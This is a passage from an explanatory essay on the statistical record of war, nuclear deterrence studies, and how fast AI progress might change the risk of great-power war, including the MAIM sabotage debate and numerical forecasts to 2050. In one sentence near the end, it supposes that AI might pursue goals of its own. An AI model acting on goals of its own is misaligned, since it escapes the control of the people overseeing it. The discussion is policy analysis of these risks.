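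$$\frac{(x/2)^{-0.53}}{x^{-0.53}} = 2^{0.53} \approx 1.44$$

or 44 percent. If twice as many wars started and their sizes stayed the same, the number above $x$ would rise by 100 percent. To have the same effect, a new weapon would have to make every war about 3.7 times as deadly.

Doubling the deaths in every war doubles total deaths, while doubling the number of wars typically multiplies total deaths by about 3.7, because each additional war could be an enormous one. The 3.7 figure holds only as long as deaths per war follow the power law.

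The same formula gives a rough limit on the effect of medicine. If every army in the world moved from three wounded per death to ten, with just as many soldiers hit, deaths would fall to 36 percent of their former level and the number of wars above a given large size would fall by about 41 percent. The real effect must be much smaller, since few armies have American medical care, but it could account for part of the decline researchers have found since 1950.

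### Nuclear weapons and peace between the great powers

Nuclear weapons could lower the number of wars and greatly increase the size of the worst one. Soldiers can protect themselves from artillery by spreading out, but the people of a city cannot. In the main report of Dupuy's 1964 study, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found no weapon except the atomic bomb whose invention alone changed the balance of power. Other weapons did so only after someone had worked out how to use them.

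Roland credits nuclear weapons with the fall in war deaths he found between 1950 and 1995. The hydrogen bomb made enormous destructive power affordable, and long-range missiles could deliver it to any target. In his view, this made nuclear weapons the first in history that their owners did not dare to use. His argument best explains why some wars did not happen, such as one between the United States and the Soviet Union. It explains the whole decline less well, because most people killed in war during those decades died in places such as Korea, Vietnam, Iran and Iraq, where at least one side had no nuclear weapons.

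Luck alone probably doesn't explain the absence of war between great powers since the Korean War ended in 1953. Even at the low rate Fearon found for 1815 to 1913 (four wars), we would expect about three such wars in that time, and the chance of none is about 5 percent. But four wars are too few to estimate a rate well, and the calculation doesn't explain why the wars stopped. Trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars are also possible reasons.

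### Statistical tests of deterrence

The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus tested deterrence more directly in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was far less likely when both had them, but militarized disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. His results suggest that the spread of nuclear weapons could increase the danger of war until both rivals have them.

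Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalyzed the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and noted that the earlier results implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Such extreme figures can appear when a category contains no wars, because moving the estimated risk closer to zero always improves the model's fit. Using methods better suited to this problem, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states did not differ significantly from other pairs in their risk of war. Pairs with one nuclear state had more minor conflicts but not more wars. They think the additional minor conflicts occur because states take on wider interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

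This result does not show that deterrence fails, because the nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, several of them allies. If these pairs fought as rarely as the average pair of states, they would probably have no wars in sixty years even without nuclear weapons. The size of the deterrent effect therefore depends on how often rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union would otherwise have fought, which researchers can only guess at from other rivalries.

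Two nuclear states can fight each other, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil region in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. The Correlates of War dataset lists the conflict as an interstate war, but it stayed small and was confined to a mountainous border area. Some theorists argue that nuclear weapons encourage such clashes because each side trusts the other to avoid a larger war, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox.

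*Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley, 2007) found that crises were more likely to end without violence if nuclear states were involved, and that the risk of war fell further as the number of nuclear states in the crisis increased. This supports the idea that leaders become more careful when the stakes are higher. But the study includes only crises that someone was willing to risk, so it cannot show whether nuclear weapons make crises more or less common. Nuclear weapons have also caused some conflicts, since states have attacked rivals' nuclear programs.

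### Eighty years without a nuclear war

These tests don't measure how deadly a war would be if deterrence failed. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. Their highest estimate for a war between India and Pakistan was over two billion. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the true death tolls could be much lower.

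Whether nuclear weapons save lives on average can depend on how rare nuclear war is. Suppose that without them, a great power war would break out once every fifty years and kill 20 million people, an average of 400,000 a year. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but a nuclear war would kill two billion people. Nuclear weapons would then save lives on average only if nuclear war happened less than once every 5,000 years.

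| Average time between nuclear wars | Average deaths per year | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 million | 20% |
| 100 years | 20 million | 45% |
| 500 years | 4 million | 85% |
| 5,000 years | 400,000 | 98% |
| 50,000 years | 40,000 | 99.8% |

Eighty years of peace are almost equally consistent with the last three rows. Yet in the row for 500 years, nuclear weapons kill ten times as many people as they save, while in the last row they prevent nine-tenths of the deaths. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the record rules out only rates higher than about one nuclear war every 27 years. Ruling out a rate of one every 5,000 years would take almost 15,000 years of peace.

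There have been more near misses, so they provide more data. Historical work that Spagat and colleagues cite found that the Korean War came very close to nuclear use. In October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. An officer on board later recalled that the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo until others calmed him, though some of the crew disputed this. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

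These events show that a nuclear war could have started through error or confusion, but it is hard to say how close any of them came. Other officers might have caught the mistakes, and some incidents are probably still secret. If there were ten serious near misses in eighty years and each had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, there would be a nuclear war about once every 800 years. With a 10 percent chance, it would be once every 80 years, and with a 0.1 percent chance, once every 8,000. In the example, nuclear weapons save lives only at the lowest of these rates, and historians cannot estimate the chance that precisely.

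## What the record suggests about war during rapid AI progress

By late 2026, AI was helping to speed up its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents had taken on a crucial role in building new AI systems. They think this may be the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one faster. By March 2025, investment in training AI had doubled every year for almost a decade, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

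Much of the argument about AI and war concerns AI that may not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would do nearly all of it far better. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts on average gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues write that many experts now expect AGI within ten years and that a few think it has already arrived.

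Armies already use AI in war, mostly to guide drones and find targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software that steers Ukrainian drones without a human pilot had raised their hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that image-recognition software had helped choose targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine the same year that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants.

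None of this fighting began because of AI, so it offers little evidence about whether AI makes war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2025), which compares the United States, China, Russia, India and Ukraine, argues that the strategic effects of AI depend more on politics and institutions than on the technology.

### Why an AI race could lead to war

Nuclear powers avoid war with each other largely because each could retaliate. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very fast research could remove this deterrent. One state might develop technology, unknown to its rivals, that prevented them from retaliating. A rival that expected this might decide to fight while it still could. Leaders might also misjudge such a fast-changing situation and go to war even if peace was in everyone's interest.

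80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* explains that falling behind in AI could look dangerous because a rival's economy might grow at an unprecedented rate, and its army might gain new weapons or a way to track and disable nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this fear undermines the usual case for racing, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage should also expect other states to take great risks to prevent it.

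AI could also encourage the false hopes of quick victory that O'Hanlon describes. Writing for Brookings, he warns that AI can speed up attacks on command systems, so an aggressor might think it could remove an enemy's leaders in one strike. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. Two states could therefore easily disagree about which is stronger. One might even enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its weapons.

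A great power war could also grow out of a smaller one. Great powers often support opposite sides in a regional war while denying their role and restraining their allies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that autonomous weapons and faster decisions would make it harder to deny involvement and restrain allies, and that fake images and disinformation would make governments less able to trust each other's messages in a crisis. It leaves open how large this danger is compared with more direct routes to war.

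### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. They are most concerned about a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could neutralize every other state's nuclear forces, for example by locating all their submarines. A state racing toward such a monopoly would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. If every state knew that its rivals would disable such a project, none would have much reason to start one. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

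Sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as hackers spoiling an AI's training. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary because AI projects are very vulnerable to spies and hackers. Building a data center underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. To prevent a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on how such a conflict would escalate, allow inspections, and build data centers far from cities.

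Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, disputes nearly every step. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know when to attack, because no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. He thinks the analogy to nuclear deterrence fails because deterrence worked when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be constantly ready to strike first.

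Better security could make MAIM more dangerous by eliminating the safest forms of sabotage first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to spies and hackers, rivals could stop them only by threatening missile strikes.

The history of nuclear programs partly supports each side. States have sabotaged and bombed rivals' nuclear facilities, usually without starting a war, but the strikes on Iran led to one. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could each answer an attack with them. The threat of nuclear retaliation makes a large open attack on either country's AI projects much less likely, but it deters covert sabotage less because the victim might not know who was responsible.

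### AI and the conditions for war

In a 2025 article, four RAND researchers examined six ways AI could contribute to a major war, including preventive attack, easier aggression, social upheaval, accidents and bad advice from AI systems. They concluded that none was likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons still deter attacks. The accuracy of this conclusion depends on how AI affects several conditions that mattered in earlier conflicts.

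Researchers disagree about how large and lasting the power shift would be. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr instead expects many small steps, with AI far ahead in some fields and much less useful in others. Discoveries would need testing and manufacturing before they changed the balance of power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller similarly expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI.

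Historical evidence supports the gradual view. Dupuy's team found that armies typically took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon, and Ding found that general-purpose technologies took decades to spread through an economy. An OpenAI paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. AI might shorten these delays by helping with design and manufacturing. A slow shift in power can also lead to war if it continues long enough, so gradual progress lowers the risk of a sudden attack more than the risk of war overall.

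Advanced AI requires enormous data centers, whose construction and electricity use are hard to hide from rivals. But Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that outsiders cannot easily tell who is using a data center, what for, or how good the algorithms are. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that China will probably track American projects closely and that American security probably could not prevent it. It also says that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore be less alarmed than the United States by the same evidence.

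This kind of partial visibility is dangerous in models of preventive war because a state can see enough to be afraid without knowing whether its fear is justified. Even people who expect AGI disagree about whether faster progress makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race could be safer, because the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

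New weapons have usually taken five to ten years to spread from the first country to the other leading military powers. AI may spread faster because spies can steal it, so some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect any lead to be brief. A brief lead gives rivals less reason to fear permanent domination, but it also gives the leader a reason to use its advantage before losing it.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and judges the overall chance of war to be low. It finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, which ended without a preventive attack.

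**Whether AI favors attack.** Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine stop Russian advances. In a chapter of the same collection, Fearon predicts that AI will favor defenders on land, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors and faster targeting would expose them. Hacking might also discourage attack, since a government that doubts its own systems has a reason not to start a complicated operation. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids, but neither is a way to take and hold territory.

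Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike, and AI fits that description well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, note that military and civilian AI often work the same way, so states can't easily verify what a rival's system is for. This makes it hard for states to reassure each other even if AI turns out to favor defense. The evidence on this condition is mixed, and the historical link between easier attack and more frequent war is weak.

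AI would be most dangerous if it let one nuclear power disarm another before it could retaliate. Fearon thinks this is unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy or disable every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that an AI-driven economic boom in a rival country would not change that.

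This is the strongest argument against an AI-caused great power war, but it depends on leaders believing it. Karl Mueller stresses that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a disarming weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. Fearon accepts that the countermeasures would create new dangers. Accidents would be harder to correct if a state hid warheads abroad or launched missiles it could no longer contact.

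Fear of a surprise attack could also lead a government to let computers decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but other nuclear powers might not follow that rule. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Even if that is right, a human leader could still start one because of bad information from an AI system.

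Robots could reduce the number of soldiers a country loses in war, which might make its leaders more willing to use force. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes existing research on unmanned weapons as unclear on this point. The effect is most plausible in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, since robots would not protect the attacker's cities from a nuclear strike.

In the earlier example of preventive war, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning would not attack if the war destroyed at least half of everything at stake, even if the state was about to lose all its power. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than that. But leaders may value national survival or independence so highly that this comparison doesn't hold. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They see a similar danger over Taiwan, which makes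 a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

### From the historical rate to a forecast

The fitted power law gives a starting point. It implies about 0.46 wars per century as deadly as the Second World War. For the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, that is an expected 0.11 such wars, or about a 10 percent chance of at least one. Uncertainty about the exponent alone widens this to between 4 and 28 percent. If AI multiplies the rate of such wars by $m$, the chance becomes

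$$1 - e^{-0.11\,m}$$

| Effect of AI on the rate of very large wars | Chance of at least one, 2027–2050 |
|---|---|
| Halves it | 5% |
| No effect | 10% |
| Raises it by 30 percent | 13% |
| Doubles it | 20% |
| Triples it | 28% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 67% |

Few published estimates of $m$ exist. *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, by a researcher at Rethink Priorities, suggests that AI systems built for specific tasks make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 percent more likely. This figure is a personal judgment and covers only nuclear war. Applying it to all very large wars would raise the forecast only from 10 to 13 percent. The historical record can't confirm or rule out an effect of that size. Even if thirty years of rapid change doubled the rate of large wars, a statistical test would miss the increase about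 60 percent of the time.

A forecaster therefore has to rely mainly on the conditions for war. The threat of nuclear retaliation and slow adoption suggest a small effect, while uncertainty about who is stronger and fear of falling behind suggest a larger one. A multiplier between one half and two, which gives a chance of 5 to 20 percent, seems easy to defend on this evidence. A multiplier of ten would need much stronger support, such as signs that AI could disarm a nuclear power or that leaders believed it could.

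AI might also make wars more likely to escalate without making them more frequent. If the power-law exponent fell from 1.53 to 1.46, the forecast would rise from 10 to 17 percent. Such a small change in the exponent would be almost impossible to detect in the record.

Published forecasts provide a rough check. The next table converts five of the forecasts given by 80,000 Hours into average chances per year, because they cover different periods.

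| Forecast | Date | Chance | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers before 2050 (80,000 Hours' own estimate) | About 2023 | 33% | 1.5% |
| World war with over ten million deaths before 2050 (Metaculus) | March 2023 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Large nuclear war by 2070 (Metaculus) | March 2023 | 11% | 0.2% |
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | June 2023 | 17% | 1.6% |
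| War between the United States and Russia before 2050, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | June 2023 | 20% | 0.8% |

The forecast of a world war on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, is close to the historical rate. The power law gives about a 0.6 percent chance per year of a war with ten million battle deaths, while the forecast also counts civilian deaths. The forecasters may still have raised their estimates because of AI and lowered them because of nuclear deterrence. Their forecasts are more than three years old and predate much of the recent progress in AI, so they are a better check on the base rate than on AI's effect.

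80,000 Hours gives a higher figure because it includes smaller great power wars. It starts from about two such wars per century, which would imply an 80 percent chance of at least one war over 80 years. It then considers whether nuclear weapons, trade, democracy and international institutions have lowered the risk since 1945. The starting point depends heavily on what counts as a great power war, since Levy's list has about thirteen wars between great powers per century.

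### If AI is unlike any earlier technology

One objection to all these calculations is that AI differs too much from earlier technologies. Unlike a tank, AI might speed up research on every kind of weapon at once. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade. Technology did not advance that fast in any period in the record of war since 1495. AI might also pursue goals of its own, which no earlier weapon could do.

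This is a good reason to trust the historical rate less, but it is equally a reason to distrust arguments that the risk must rise. Rendall and colleagues write that advanced AI could promote peace by reducing scarcity, helping states monitor arms agreements and make more binding promises, and correcting some of the errors that lead governments into war. They conclude that its overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict. Fearon argues that if people may imagine a superintelligence with any ability the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and have no way to choose among policies.

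Cotton-Barratt argues that deep uncertainty is itself alarming. If AI is as likely to divide the risk of war by ten as to multiply it by ten, the chance of a very large war by 2050 in the example above would be either 1 percent or 67 percent. The average is 34 percent, more than three times the original estimate, because at best AI removes a risk that was already fairly low.

The arithmetic is correct, but the higher average comes from the assumption that the two outcomes are equally likely. If a tenfold fall were ten times as likely as a tenfold rise, the expected number of wars would be unchanged:

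$$\frac{10}{11}\times 0.1 + \frac{1}{11}\times 10 = 1$$

Because AI is new, the range of reasonable estimates is wider, running from 1 to 67 percent in this example. But a forecaster needs evidence about what AI will do before moving the central estimate up or down.

A wide range can still justify precautions, especially ones that would help at either end. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of progress. Mazarr would add public commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Such promises would be hard to trust on their own, so he would combine them with better intelligence and data centers that are more dispersed and harder to disable.
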